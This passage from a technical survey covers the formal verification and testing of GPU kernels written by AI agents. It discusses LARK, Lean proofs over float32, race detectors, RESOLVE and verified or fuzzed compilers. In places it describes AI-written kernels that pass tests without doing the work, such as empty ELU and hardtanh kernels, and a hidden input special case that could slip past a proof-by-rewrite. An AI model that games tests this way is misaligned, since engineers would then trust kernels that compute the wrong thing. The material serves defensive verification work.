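| Level 2, PTX | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 107 million |
| Level 2, PTX | GLM 5.3 | 1 of 5 | 72 million |
| Production kernels | GLM 5.3 or Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 199 million |

Most of these tokens are earlier parts of the conversation, which the agent rereads at every turn. GLM 5.3 used 466 million input tokens, or about $73, per certified Level 1 kernel, counting failed attempts on PTX and CUDA. That is cheap for a kernel that will run on thousands of GPUs, but expensive for a search that tries hundreds of candidates. It makes sense to run ordinary tests first and try to prove only the best candidates that pass.

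A proof attempt can fail even when the kernel is correct. No model could verify the depthwise convolution in any language, although Zhang, Nie and colleagues found nothing wrong with the kernel or the theorem. The proof was too long and intricate for the agents to finish within their limits.

The team also tested LARK on 42 mutants of kernels it had already certified, and LARK rejected all of them. Fixed checks caught 11 before any agent started work, 10 failed their race-freedom proofs, and three needed assumptions that the task did not allow. For the remaining 18, an AI model studied the failed proof and concluded that the kernel computed a different function, and a second model agreed. In other runs, though, a model blamed a correct kernel three times before a second one overruled it. A wrong diagnosis can waste a proof attempt but cannot cause a faulty kernel to be certified.

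The production results need a larger caveat, because the team rewrote each kernel to fit LARK's input format. Eight of the nine certified versions behave differently from the originals. For example, some treat 64-bit indices as 32-bit. The largest change was to a vLLM kernel that multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits. The certified version uses float16 weights and has no 4-bit decoding, so the proof doesn't cover the operation that distinguishes this kernel from ordinary matrix multiplication.

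LARK rejected the tenth kernel, a softmax from the training project llm.c, because of a data race. Threads whose position falls past the end of a row instead read the row's last output, which another thread may be writing at the same time. They discard the value, so the final answer is correct and no comparison of outputs could reveal the race. LARK rejects harmless races along with harmful ones. The kernel passed after a one-line change removed the unnecessary read.

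### Refusals and gaps in LARK

LARK refuses any kernel that uses a feature outside its model. The list includes:

- bfloat16 and 8-bit numbers
- atomic operations
- asynchronous copies and the newer tensor core instructions that run alongside other work
- arrays that the kernel reaches through a list of indices
- blocks with more than one dimension

These limits exclude much of the code that large AI companies depend on, including every bfloat16 kernel and the fastest matrix multiplications on recent NVIDIA GPUs, which use the asynchronous features. The certified PTX kernels were on average 2.6 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler, but all of them ran in under 12 microseconds on fairly small inputs. On batched matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's library was about 1.3 times as fast as the certified kernel.

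Like the equivalence checkers, a LARK certificate does not cover rounding or overflow, which the team checks with an ordinary GPU test. It also doesn't guarantee that the kernel stays inside the memory the calling program has set aside, because the proof models memory as unbounded and the theorem covers only the output array. An engineer needs a separate check for out-of-bounds writes, such as the one VerCors provides.

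### Proofs about float32 values

Proofs can also use floating-point arithmetic directly. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds and tries to prove that a kernel returns exactly the float32 values its specification defines.

1. A fixed program translates the PyTorch reference into a Lean specification.
2. An agent writes a CUDA kernel with VerCors annotations.
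3. Another fixed program translates the kernel into a sequential Lean program, on the assumption that it has no data races.
4. An SMT solver tries to prove that the Lean program matches the specification. If it fails, a second agent can work on the proof.
5. VerCors checks the CUDA kernel for races and memory errors, which tests the assumption in step 3.
6. If either check fails, the first agent gets the error messages and writes a new version. It has five valid attempts.

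Browne and colleagues tried two models on 30 KernelBench problems.

| Problems passed, of 30 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the specification (Lean) | 30 | 18 |
| No races or memory errors (VerCors) | 23 | 23 |
| Both checks | 22 | 11 |

When VerCors failed to verify a kernel, the cause was often missing annotations rather than a bug. In one matrix multiplication written by Claude Opus 5, every memory access was already valid, but VerCors couldn't confirm this until the agent stated the array sizes and repeated them inside the loops.

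Functions such as exp are particularly hard to handle in float32 proofs. The floating-point standard fixes the exact result of addition and multiplication but only recommends correct rounding for exp. Different chips and libraries may therefore return slightly different values, and Lean has no definition that matches NVIDIA's version bit for bit. Browne and colleagues leave exp uninterpreted, meaning Lean treats it as an unknown function that always returns the same output for the same input.

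This is enough to verify a sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The specification applies the same unknown function to the same −x, and the remaining steps are ordinary float32 arithmetic, so the results match no matter what exp returns. Lean can't prove that the kernel's formula equals exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)). The two formulas are equal over the reals but differ in float32. For x = 100, exp(x) overflows to infinity and the second formula gives "not a number" (NaN), while the first gives 1.

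Treating a function such as exp as unknown also reveals when a kernel calls a different one. GPT-5.6 Terra once replaced exp with a faster, less accurate NVIDIA version. The translator gave that version its own name, the proof failed, and the model switched back. The method assumes that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exp, which may not hold if the PyTorch reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU.

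### Negative zero and NaN

Proofs over float32 can detect differences that don't exist over the real numbers. Float32 has two zeros, +0 and −0. One kernel written by Claude Opus 5 ended with a ReLU that replaced y with 0 only if y < 0. Since −0 is not less than 0, the kernel returned −0 where the specification required +0. An ordinary test can't detect this because the two zeros compare as equal. The difference matters only in rare cases, such as when later code divides by the result and gets −∞ instead of +∞.

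The agent next tried replacing y whenever y ≤ 0, which was correct on every input. The system still rejected this version because the automatic proof search couldn't connect it to the way the specification was written, but a third version passed.

The NaN case arose in softmax. GPT-5.6 Terra found the largest score in each row with fmaxf, a CUDA function that ignores NaN if its other input is a number. The specification's maximum returns NaN in that case, and the system rejected all five of the model's attempts. Browne and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy. The two maximums do differ, but in a standard softmax the difference should not affect the final output. A NaN score makes exp return NaN, which makes the row's total and then every output NaN, whichever maximum the kernel uses. This argument couldn't be used in Lean because exp was uninterpreted, so its result for NaN was unspecified.

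In other kernels, the same choice can hide a failure. A ReLU written as fmaxf(x, 0) turns NaN into 0, so an engineer watching for NaN values would miss an earlier error in the calculation.

### The cost of exact agreement

A proof of float32 equality makes the order of additions part of the specification. A fast kernel that adds in a different order would fail, even if it were more accurate than the specification. The method therefore suits elementwise operations and simple loops better than the heavily optimized kernels that engineers most want to check. Browne and colleagues did not aim for speed.

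Matching the Lean specification also doesn't guarantee matching PyTorch's output on a GPU, because PyTorch's matrix multiplication uses its own order of operations. Compilation can change the output bits too. The proof covers the CUDA source, but NVIDIA's compiler by default merges multiplications and additions that the source rounds separately.

### Comparing the four systems

| System | What it proves | Arithmetic | How the kernel gets into the proof | Reported cost |
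|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | Memory safety and race freedom; equivalence for elementwise kernels | Integers or reals | VerCors reads the CUDA code; an AI model writes the specification it must meet | About 3 minutes per kernel for the safety check |
| Kuiper | Safety, race freedom and equivalence | Exact floating-point for simple operations; ≈ for the rest | An agent writes it in Kuiper, and a fixed program converts it to CUDA | None given; agents plus human review |
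| LARK | Race freedom, termination and equivalence | Reals | A fixed program translates it and checks the translation by reversing it | 72–315 million input tokens per kernel |
| Lean and VerCors | Equality with a specification; safety and race freedom | Float32, with functions such as exp uninterpreted | A fixed program translates it into a sequential version | 9 hours for 30 problems with Claude Opus 5; 14 with GPT-5.6 Terra |

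The systems can't be ranked by their success rates because the tasks differed. ProofWright had to verify another model's kernels with only small edits for compatibility. Kuiper's agents could choose an algorithm that was easy to prove correct, and they had human help. Browne and colleagues selected problems that their translators could handle and let the agent rewrite a kernel after each failure. LARK's agents had to prove fixed kernels correct without human help, but the system has so far been tried on only 17 benchmark tasks and 10 adapted production kernels.

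## Races between threads, and tests combined with proofs

A kernel with a data race can pass every test on one GPU and fail on another. For example, in a tiled matrix multiplication like the one LARK verified, each block works in rounds. In each round, it copies a slab of each matrix into shared memory and then multiplies the slabs, with a barrier after each step. A coding agent might remove the second barrier to save time.

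For example, one output is the product of the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and a column of ones, which should be 10. Each round covers two of the four products, so shared memory holds 1 and 2 in the first round and 3 and 4 in the second. Without the second barrier, a warp that finishes early can overwrite the 2 with a 4 before a slower warp has read the 2. The slower warp then computes 1 + 4 in the first round and 3 + 4 in the second, and returns 12.

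On many GPUs this would almost never happen. The early warp has to fetch the 4 from global memory, which is slow, so the other warp has usually read the 2 before the 4 arrives. On a chip with faster memory, or one that lets warps drift further apart, the 4 can arrive first. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer*, the manual for a set of debugging tools, lists failure on a different GPU as a typical symptom of a race.

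A new compiler can break a kernel that has a data race, too. Data races are undefined behaviour in CUDA, so a compiler may assume they never happen. *SuperCollider* (Stephenson, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Every thread in a block sets a shared total to 0, waits at a barrier, and then adds 1 to the total four times through atomic operations. With 256 threads, the result should be 1,024. The threads race to write the 0. Although they all write the same number, a compiler that assumes there is no race could infer that only one thread is running and replace the whole calculation with the number 4. This is a reason to fix even races that look harmless, such as the one LARK found in llm.c.

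### Race freedom and determinism

The shared total is an example of a race without nondeterminism. If the compiler leaves the code as written, the answer is 1,024 no matter which thread writes its 0 last.

A kernel can also be nondeterministic without a data race. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model routes three tokens to an expert that has room for two. The kernel assigns each place through an atomic operation, so there is no data race. But it drops the token that arrives last, and the order of arrival can change from run to run.

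Nondeterminism and races also need different evidence. Two runs with different outputs are enough to prove nondeterminism. To prove a race, someone has to look inside a run or at the code and show that nothing orders two conflicting accesses.

### GPUVerify

*GPUVerify* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2012) introduced a static race detector, also called GPUVerify. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives a developer's account of how the detector works.

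1. **Choose one order.** Like Volta, GPUVerify analyses a single order of the threads. This is enough for kernels that synchronize only through barriers.
2. **Keep two threads.** A race is a conflict between two threads, so GPUVerify checks an arbitrary pair. It assumes that the other threads may have left anything in shared memory.
3. **Compare their accesses.** GPUVerify records which locations each thread reads and writes between barriers, and an SMT solver checks whether they can conflict.
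4. **Handle loops.** The proof needs invariants, which are facts that stay true in every round of a loop. GPUVerify guesses a large number of them and discards those it can't prove.

In the matrix example, one thread writes to a slot for the next round while another may still be reading it for the current one. GPUVerify would report this race regardless of timing. If it finds no problem, the kernel has no data races and no barrier divergence, in which only some of a block's threads reach a barrier. That guarantee assumes GPUVerify has no relevant bugs and does not cover whether the kernel computes the right function.

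The main drawback is false alarms. Some kernels are safe only because of values that other threads have written, and step 2 discards those values. GPUVerify may also fail to infer an invariant, and Donaldson writes that the resulting report looks just like one for a real bug.

Other false alarms come from ignoring the CPU code that launches the kernel. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (Nayak, Ghosh and Basu, 2026) describes an NVIDIA program that adds up an array. In its last kernel, one thread per block writes the total to position 0. This is safe because the CPU code always launches a single block, but a tool that reads only the kernel has to allow for several. Across 22 programs, up to 79% of the races that static tools reported were false. The paper's tool, HGRD, also reads the CPU code and found 15 real races with no false alarms.

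This dependence matters in code review because an agent that only changes the launch code, raising the number of blocks from one to two, would create a race in a kernel it didn't edit.

### Compute Sanitizer and SuperCollider

Dynamic tools watch a kernel while it runs. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer contains four of them.

| Tool | What it reports |
|---|---|
| memcheck | Accesses outside an array or at misaligned addresses |
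| racecheck | Conflicting accesses to shared memory without proper synchronization |
| initcheck | Reads of memory that nothing has written |
| synccheck | Misused barriers, such as one that only part of a block reaches |

Racecheck should report a write-after-read hazard in the faulty matrix kernel and identify the two instructions involved. It tracks barriers as well as memory accesses, so it can flag a missing barrier even when the output happens to be correct.

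Racecheck's largest gap is that it covers only shared memory. Stephenson and colleagues ran it on 446 small kernels, and it found races in 40 (15%) of the 266 that had them. It slowed 59 larger programs by a factor of 178 on average and timed out on many others. Even within shared memory, a clean report doesn't guarantee that there are no races. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 2026 include fixes for races that racecheck had missed, as well as for false alarms.

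SuperCollider, which Stephenson and colleagues built at NVIDIA, uses a simpler method. A modified compiler makes the program do each ordinary read twice, with a random pause in between. If the slow warp in the matrix example reads a 2, pauses and then reads a 4, another thread must have overwritten the slot, so there is a race. A similar check follows each write.

The method also works on global memory, slows programs about sixfold on average, and raises no false alarms. It found over 90 races in libraries and benchmarks, and another in NVIDIA's CUDA programming guide. But it catches only races that occur during the run. It caught 60 of the 266 racy kernels (23%) with the smallest input, and up to 92% with larger inputs.

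### How RESOLVE tests for determinism

RESOLVE, which Vedadi Gargary and colleagues presented in 2026, uses tests to check a kernel's synchronization and a proof to check what it computes. It first tests whether the kernel is deterministic. This test works on the compiled binary, so the kernel can be written in any language that compiles for NVIDIA GPUs, but the kernel's shapes must be fixed.

1. **Count.** RESOLVE runs the kernel and counts its memory accesses, which shows how much recording space the next step needs.
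2. **Trace.** It records the address and thread of each access, for a random sample of blocks if the kernel is large. Two accesses are a potential conflict if they overlap and at least one is a write.
3. **Delay.** It runs the kernel again and randomly holds up some of the accesses that might conflict, for up to 5,000 clock cycles. It then compares all of memory, bit for bit, with a run that had no delays.

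In the matrix example, the trace would show one warp reading a slot that another later overwrites. Without the barrier, delaying the read would change the result from 10 to 12. With the barrier in place, the overwriting warp would wait and the result would stay 10. RESOLVE does not track barriers, so it can't distinguish these two cases from the trace alone. It reports a problem only if the output changes.

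Tracing saves a lot of work. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write an optimized kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. Tracing found no potential conflicts in 41 of the kernels, so testing those required no added delays. The median test took 88 seconds, whereas adding delays at random had taken hours per kernel in early trials.

### From a complicated kernel to a proof

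If the candidate is deterministic and matches the reference bit for bit in every test, RESOLVE accepts it without a proof. Otherwise, an agent rewrites both kernels with as little concurrency as possible. The agent cannot use barriers or atomic operations, but it can split one kernel into several. The rewritten kernels usually run on a single thread, or on one warp if they need tensor cores.

RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if its output matches the original's bit for bit on every test input. A single-threaded version of the matrix kernel would therefore have to add the products in the same order as the original.

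Agents then translate both rewrites into Kuiper, and RESOLVE again tests that each translation gives the same bits. An agent writes a specification from the reference alone, so the candidate can't influence it. Finally, agents use Kuiper's ≈ relation, which ignores rounding, to prove that both programs satisfy the specification.

The specification has to determine the output completely. If it required only that a program finish safely, a matrix multiplication and a softmax could both satisfy it. RESOLVE has no automatic check for this, so the team inspected the specifications by hand.

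### Results on KernelBench

All 100 kernels had passed KernelBench's tolerance tests. RESOLVE found that 15 matched their references bit for bit and that two were empty, with no memory accesses. The empty kernels were meant to compute ELU and hardtanh. Like ReLU, these operations leave KernelBench's usual inputs unchanged, so returning the input was probably enough to pass.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues took 14 of the other kernels through the full process, and 11 passed. Two of the remaining three used low-level instructions that Kuiper did not support. The third, a sigmoid, replaced the exponential with a Taylor polynomial.

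Like the equivalence checkers, RESOLVE rejects such approximations, however accurate they are. It would even reject a swap between the degree-10 and degree-11 Taylor polynomials for e^x, although at x = 1 they differ by only about 0.000000025, roughly a tenth of the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers near e.

The median time for the 14 kernels was about 143 minutes, of which the specification and proof took 112 and the rewriting 29. The agents could consult Martínez and Sorensen's verified Kuiper programs for the same 100 tasks, help they would not have on a new kind of kernel.

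### Which synchronization faults RESOLVE catches

To test the determinism check, the team had an agent add synchronization faults to the 100 kernels, for example by deleting a barrier or making several threads write to the same memory location. This produced 143 usable mutants, and RESOLVE caught 92.

| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Caught | 92 |
| Missed: the race never changes the final output | 28 |
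| Missed: the conflict is within a single warp | 20 |
| Missed: the faulty code never runs | 3 |

The 28 kernels whose output never changes are deterministic, so passing them is correct by RESOLVE's standard. But they contain races that could produce wrong output under a future compiler. RESOLVE caught 92 (66%) of the 140 mutants that remain after excluding the three whose faulty code never runs.

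RESOLVE misses conflicts within a warp because the tool that inserts the delays also forces the warp's threads back into step. It also can't delay asynchronous copies, or expose a conflict between blocks that never run at the same time. SuperCollider can cover part of this gap, because it checks whether threads in a warp write to the same address and can renumber blocks so that distant ones run at the same time. But it has to recompile the kernel, which isn't possible for a library that ships only as a binary.

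Of the 92 mutants that RESOLVE caught, 90 gave different results on repeated runs even without delays. An engineer without RESOLVE could therefore catch many crude synchronization faults by running a kernel several times on the same input and comparing the outputs bit for bit.

### Fused kernels and mega-kernels

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which follows attention in each layer of a language model, is a harder test. It multiplies its input by two weight matrices and combines the results, which normally takes three kernels. With agents' help, the team wrote three single-kernel versions, one each in the programming tools Triton, Gluon and CUTLASS, that run up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

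None of the three kernels matched PyTorch bit for bit, but RESOLVE proved that all three compute the same function over the reals. The Gluon and Triton versions matched each other bit for bit, so one proof covered both. Each proof took roughly an hour. The kernels use asynchronous copies, which LARK and Volta reject.

Mega-kernels gave the most practically useful results. LUCE runs all 24 layers of a small Qwen language model in one launch. FlashMoE and FastMoE are mixture-of-experts systems, and the team tested the parts that decide which tokens each expert processes. All three were nondeterministic. Agents used the determinism test to check their guesses about why, and they found and fixed four causes.

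| System | Cause | Repair | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCE | One block resets a barrier's counters while others may be arriving | Order the reset and the arrivals | −1.4% |
| LUCE | Several blocks write to the same scratch memory | Give each its own address | −1.6% |
| FlashMoE | Tokens claim places in order of arrival | Assign places independently of arrival order | +0.8% |
| FastMoE | Order of arrival decides which tokens to drop | Drop tokens independently of arrival order | +10.5% |

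All four involve different blocks and global memory, which racecheck does not check. Three appeared consistently only when RESOLVE added delays, so real faults can be harder to expose than the mutants.

The two LUCE faults are clearly bugs. The other two are harder to classify, because dropping tokens in order of arrival may be a deliberate choice for speed. But neither system's paper mentions it, and every reference implementation the team knew of drops the same tokens each time. Somebody has to decide whether the specification allows tokens to be dropped in order of arrival, since the same request can then get a different answer on a busier machine.

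The team counted a kernel as repaired once the determinism test found no more differences. Passing that test does not show that the kernel's output is correct. They then tried the rest of the process on all three systems. The repaired FastMoE kernel matched a PyTorch reference bit for bit. Kuiper does not support argmax, the operation FlashMoE needs to find the position of the largest number. LUCE uses tensor core instructions that need 128 threads, more than RESOLVE's rewriting step allows.

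### What the tests have to carry

RESOLVE can check kernels that use features no verifier can model, because its proof covers a simplified rewrite of the kernel rather than the original. Only tests check that the rewrite matches the code that will run.

For accidental mistakes, this connection is fairly strong, because comparing bits is much stricter than applying a tolerance. Suppose a bfloat16 RMSNorm kernel has its ε in the wrong place, and an agent corrects the mistake while rewriting the kernel. The outputs change by about one part in a million, which would flip the last bit of roughly one output in 5,000. A test with a million outputs should show about 200 differences, so RESOLVE would reject the rewrite. To pass the test, the agent would have to keep the mistake, and the proof would then fail.

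The connection is much weaker for a hidden exception, such as the one for 1234.5 in the softmax kernel. If the agent copies the exception into the rewrite, the proof fails and exposes it. If the agent leaves it out and no test uses 1234.5, the rewrite matches the original on every test. RESOLVE would then prove that the harmless rewrite is correct and accept the original.

Requiring determinism also rules out some legitimate kernels, such as those that add floating-point numbers through atomic operations. Only one of the 100 KernelBench kernels did this, so the drawback is minor there. It could be more serious in production code, as the 10.5% slowdown in FastMoE suggests.

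## Verified compilers, translation validation and compiler testing

NVIDIA's compiler translates a kernel's CUDA source into PTX, and another program, ptxas, translates the PTX into the binary that the GPU executes. Volta and RACER check the PTX, and ProofWright checks the CUDA source, so a mistake in a later translation, called a miscompilation, can still break a kernel that has passed. Engineers can guard against miscompilations by proving the compiler correct once, checking each translation it makes, or testing it on many programs.

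### What CompCert proves

A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as its input does. The best-known example is CompCert, which translates C into code for ordinary processors. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), defines what such a compiler has to guarantee. If it turns a source program S into a target program T without reporting an error, then

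if S is safe, then for every behaviour B: T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

Here T ⇓ B means that running T can produce behaviour B. A behaviour includes the program's input, its output and whether it finishes, but not its speed or memory use. S is safe if it never does anything undefined, such as dividing by zero.

The implication holds in only one direction because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If evaluating one argument of a function call prints "1" and evaluating another prints "2", C allows either order. T is therefore correct if it always prints "12", but not if it prints "11".

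CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, each with its own proof in Rocq. The usual method is a simulation proof. The prover picks a relation between the states of S and T and shows that it holds at the start. The prover then shows that, for every step of S, T has matching steps that have the same input and output and preserve the relation.

Leroy's example is register allocation, which assigns each variable to a processor register or a place in memory. The relation requires every variable that S will still read to have the same value as its assigned place in T. Suppose S computes x = a + b, then y = 2x, and returns y. The compiler can put x and y in the same register. Computing y then overwrites x in that register, but the relation still holds because S never reads x again.

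The original CompCert development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, roughly three-quarters of which were proof and the rest compiler code and definitions. CompCert's developers have now verified about 90% of its algorithms, including every optimization. On 64-bit ARM processors, the code it generates runs about 90% as fast as code from GCC, a standard C compiler, at GCC's first optimization level. CompCert does worse on matrix computations because it has no loop optimizations.

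CakeML, a compiler for a version of the functional language ML, is the other well-known example. Its developers also used it to compile itself inside a proof assistant.

AI agents may reduce the work such projects take. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a port of CompCert to Lean that took six weeks with coding agents working in parallel. The port was easier than a new proof would have been because the agents could follow the original definitions and arguments. Rinard used Claude Code to build a new verified compiler, described in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026).

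### Random programs and 11 compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares the compiled programs' outputs. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour, so each program has only one correct output and any disagreement means a compiler is wrong.

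In three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, a compiler framework that NVIDIA's CUDA compiler is built on. Every compiler silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

CompCert had bugs too, but they lay outside the proof. Six were in the front end, which nobody had verified at the time. One of these affected a function that returned `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. Two other bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. The assembler caught the oversized numbers.

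After the developers fixed the front end, Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and found no more wrong-code errors. No other compiler they tested had this result. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, so the study provides no evidence about the floating-point calculations that dominate AI kernels.

### Checking one translation at a time

Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation in 1998, and George Necula applied it to GCC in 2000. After each compilation, a validator compares the compiler's output with its input and rejects the output if it can't show that the two agree, so the compiler itself doesn't have to be proved correct.

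CompCert uses translation validation for the hardest part of register allocation. An unverified program chooses the registers, and a small verified checker confirms that no two conflicting variables share one. Leroy shows that any compiler combined with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, present a validator for LLVM. It compares a function before and after optimization and uses the solver Z3 to check for refinement, which means that the new version does only what the old one was allowed to do. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give an example with two functions:

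- **Plain division** returns x / y.
- **Guarded division** returns 8888 if y is 0, and x / y otherwise.

Alive2 accepts a change from plain division to a guarded version that returns 8888 when the divisor y is 0, because division by zero is undefined in LLVM and any result is allowed. It rejects the reverse change because plain division doesn't guarantee 8888 when y is 0.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite and reported 47 new bugs, even though the tests rarely failed. Many of these tests only check that the output contains an expected instruction, whereas Alive2 checks what the code does.

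Alive2 avoids false alarms, but as a result it misses some bugs. It follows loops for a limited number of rounds and doesn't check optimizations that span several functions. It detected 29 of a random sample of 36 known bugs. Large programs are harder for it to check. Compiling the database SQLite produced about 12,200 changed functions, of which Alive2 validated 2,314 and flagged 38. It did not support 7,543, and most of the rest exceeded its time limit. Floating-point operations often cause timeouts.

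### Where compiler checks help with AI-written code

Neither method applies directly to an AI-written kernel, because the agent writes the kernel instead of compiling it from a source program. If the agent adds a special case for 1234.5, a verified CUDA compiler will preserve it in the binary. The compiler also guarantees nothing about a kernel with a data race, which a forgotten barrier can cause. A translation validator would confirm only that the binary matches the flawed kernel. Comparing the kernel with its PyTorch reference still requires tests, equivalence checkers and proofs.

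These methods help in the layers below the kernel. A validator for ptxas would extend a proof about PTX to the binary. The validator would need an exact definition of the chip's instructions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists verified work on the semantics of GPU assembly. NVIDIA has not published a proof of ptxas, so engineers rely on tests that run the final binary.

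Graph compilers are a better fit for translation validation. Google's XLA and PyTorch's TorchInductor take a whole neural network as a graph of operations, simplify it, and generate kernels. A validator can treat the original graph as the source program and compare the output with it.

Checks matter most when an AI edits the compiler itself, since one mistake can affect every model the compiler builds. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Google that already find and repair faults in XLA's compiler for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Each patch needs a test that fails without it and passes with it. Other agents then review the patch, and a human maintainer has to approve it. The team limits the length of patches so that people can check them quickly.

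Cano and colleagues report that the models' errors mainly involve unwritten assumptions that one part of the compiler makes about another, and are rarely off-by-one errors. A test written for one repair can easily miss an error of the main kind, but in a verified compiler the affected proof would fail. Malicious edits are another risk because a compiler can insert hidden functionality into the programs it builds.

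### Proofs about tensor rewrites

XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 rules for replacing part of a graph with a more efficient equivalent. Most of them should work for tensors of any size and any number of axes (a list has one axis and a matrix has two). XLA's developers tested the rules but did not prove them correct. They were also cautious, and a comment on one convolution rule describes a case that "we cowardly refuse to think about".

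*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking that two programs agree for a single number of axes isn't enough. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, one program keeps the first half and another keeps every second element, starting with the first. Both then set everything after the first element to zero, so both return 1, 0. On a matrix, however, the zeroing step changes only entries outside both the first row and the first column. If the first row is 1, 2, 3, 4, the first program returns 1, 2 in that row and the second returns 1, 3.

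Testing every number of axes would never end, so Arora and colleagues proved that a limited number is sufficient. For a rule with one input tensor, the limit is

n(n − 1)/2 + m

where n is the number of different positions that the rule reads to compute one output, and m is the number of conditions it tests. The limit is never less than 1. The argument starts from a counterexample, a position where the two sides of the rule differ. Keeping a false condition false takes at most one axis, and so does keeping two positions distinct. Any other axis can go, which leaves a smaller counterexample. A rule with one read and two conditions therefore needs checks for only one and two axes. Z3 covers all sizes at once.

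TensorRight proved 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in under a second each. It also proved a more general version of the convolution rule, including the case the developers had avoided. But somebody has to restate each rule in TensorRight's own language, so the proof doesn't cover the C++ code that applies the rule in XLA.

In 2022, Amanda Liu and colleagues used Rocq to prove rewrites correct for ATL, a small language for tensor programs. MLIR-TV, from the same year, validates translations in MLIR, a framework that many AI compilers are built on.

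| System | What it checks | Operations | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | The compiler, once | Nearly all of C | Exact floating-point |
| Alive2 | Each optimization | LLVM code within one function; loops up to a limit | Exact floating-point, but often times out |
| ATL | Each rewrite rule, once | Array construction, sums and conditions | Real numbers |
| MLIR-TV | Each translation | Tensor operations in MLIR | An approximation of floating-point |
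| TensorRight | Each rewrite rule, once | Includes convolutions and sums, but not reshape, scatter or gather | Booleans, integers and real numbers |

The systems designed for tensors simplify the arithmetic because their optimizations depend on that simplification. *Axon* (2026), which is unrelated to Rinard's compiler, presents a tool that searches for faster tensor programs and checks its changes with TensorRight's method. One of these changes moves a normalization factor r across a sum, using the rule r·a + r·b = r·(a + b), which holds for real numbers but not always for floating-point ones.

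### Optimizations that change the answer

Strict preservation rules out many optimizations that AI developers want. A compiler that has to preserve every bit can't reorder a sum to use more threads. It also can't replace a × b + 0 with a × b, because if a × b is −0, adding +0 gives +0. Alive2 rejects the change for this reason.

LLVM offers "fast-math" settings that permit such rewrites. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes Alive-FP, a tool that verifies some of them. It needs several versions of the rules because LLVM's specification is ambiguous about signed zeros, infinities and "not a number" values. The settings also don't limit the error from reordering, so a validator that allows any order has to accept 0, 1 and 2 as float32 totals of 1e8, 1, −1e8 and 1.

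Fusion causes a similar problem. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compares TorchInductor with ordinary PyTorch and finds that compilation helps most when it avoids writing intermediate results to memory. But a program may depend on the rounding that happens when it stores an intermediate result in 16 bits.

Cano and colleagues found such a case in XLA. The program converted a number x to float16 and back, then subtracted the result from x to find the rounding error. For x = 1.0003, which float16 rounds to 1, the answer should be about 0.0003. By default, XLA kept the intermediate value in 32 bits and skipped both conversions, so the compiled program calculated x − x and returned zero for all 131,072 elements.

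Keeping more digits usually makes a result more accurate, so banning this policy everywhere would slow programs down for little benefit. The team forced 16-bit rounding only in that fused kernel. The fault was hard to locate because splitting the kernel to inspect it restored the rounding and removed the error.

Quantization goes further, since storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits changes nearly all of them on purpose. A compiler that quantized a float32 program without being instructed to could not satisfy a theorem like CompCert's.

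### Fuzzing AI compilers

Most developers of AI compilers therefore rely on fuzzing, which tests a program on many generated inputs. A compiler's inputs are themselves programs. NNSmith, published in 2023, generates random neural networks, using a solver to keep the tensor shapes compatible. It then compares each compiled network's output with a reference. It found 72 new bugs in four systems, including PyTorch. NeuRI, also from 2023, learns from recorded programs which combinations of operations are valid, and found 100 new bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Later tools include PolyJuice, which rewrites a network into an equivalent one and checks that the two compiled programs produce matching results.

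Google's fuzzing of XLA has led to more than 142 fixes, with another 103 under review. Most of the faults were silent. They had escaped the nearly 200,000 test cases that Google runs on several kinds of hardware.

The programs come from three sources. One tool generates random programs. Another reuses Google's autotuner, which runs real operations with many tile sizes to find the fastest and now compares the outputs from different sizes. The third source is AI agents that read the compiler's source code and write tests aimed at likely weak points.

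Two of the faults that the agents found and fixed are easy to follow:

- **A lost conversion.** A program converted 1.75 to an integer, which gives 1, and calculated a running total. The result should have been 1, 2, 3, 4, but XLA dropped the conversion and returned 1.75, 3.5 and so on.
- **A counter that was too small.** A program wrote one number to position 5 of a 300-element list. XLA numbered the positions in 8 bits, so the count started again after 256 values and position 261 also matched 5. The program overwrote both.

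Finding a fault doesn't help until somebody fixes it. The autotuner flagged an error in a fused convolution a few days before a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100, but the fix was not ready by then. In 2025, an XLA miscompilation of the top-k operation also affected Anthropic's serving code.

About 43% of the faults were in the lowest layer, which turns operations into chip instructions, and 25% were in the simplifiers and rewrites. Proofs like TensorRight's could therefore address at most about a quarter of the faults.

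### The missing oracle

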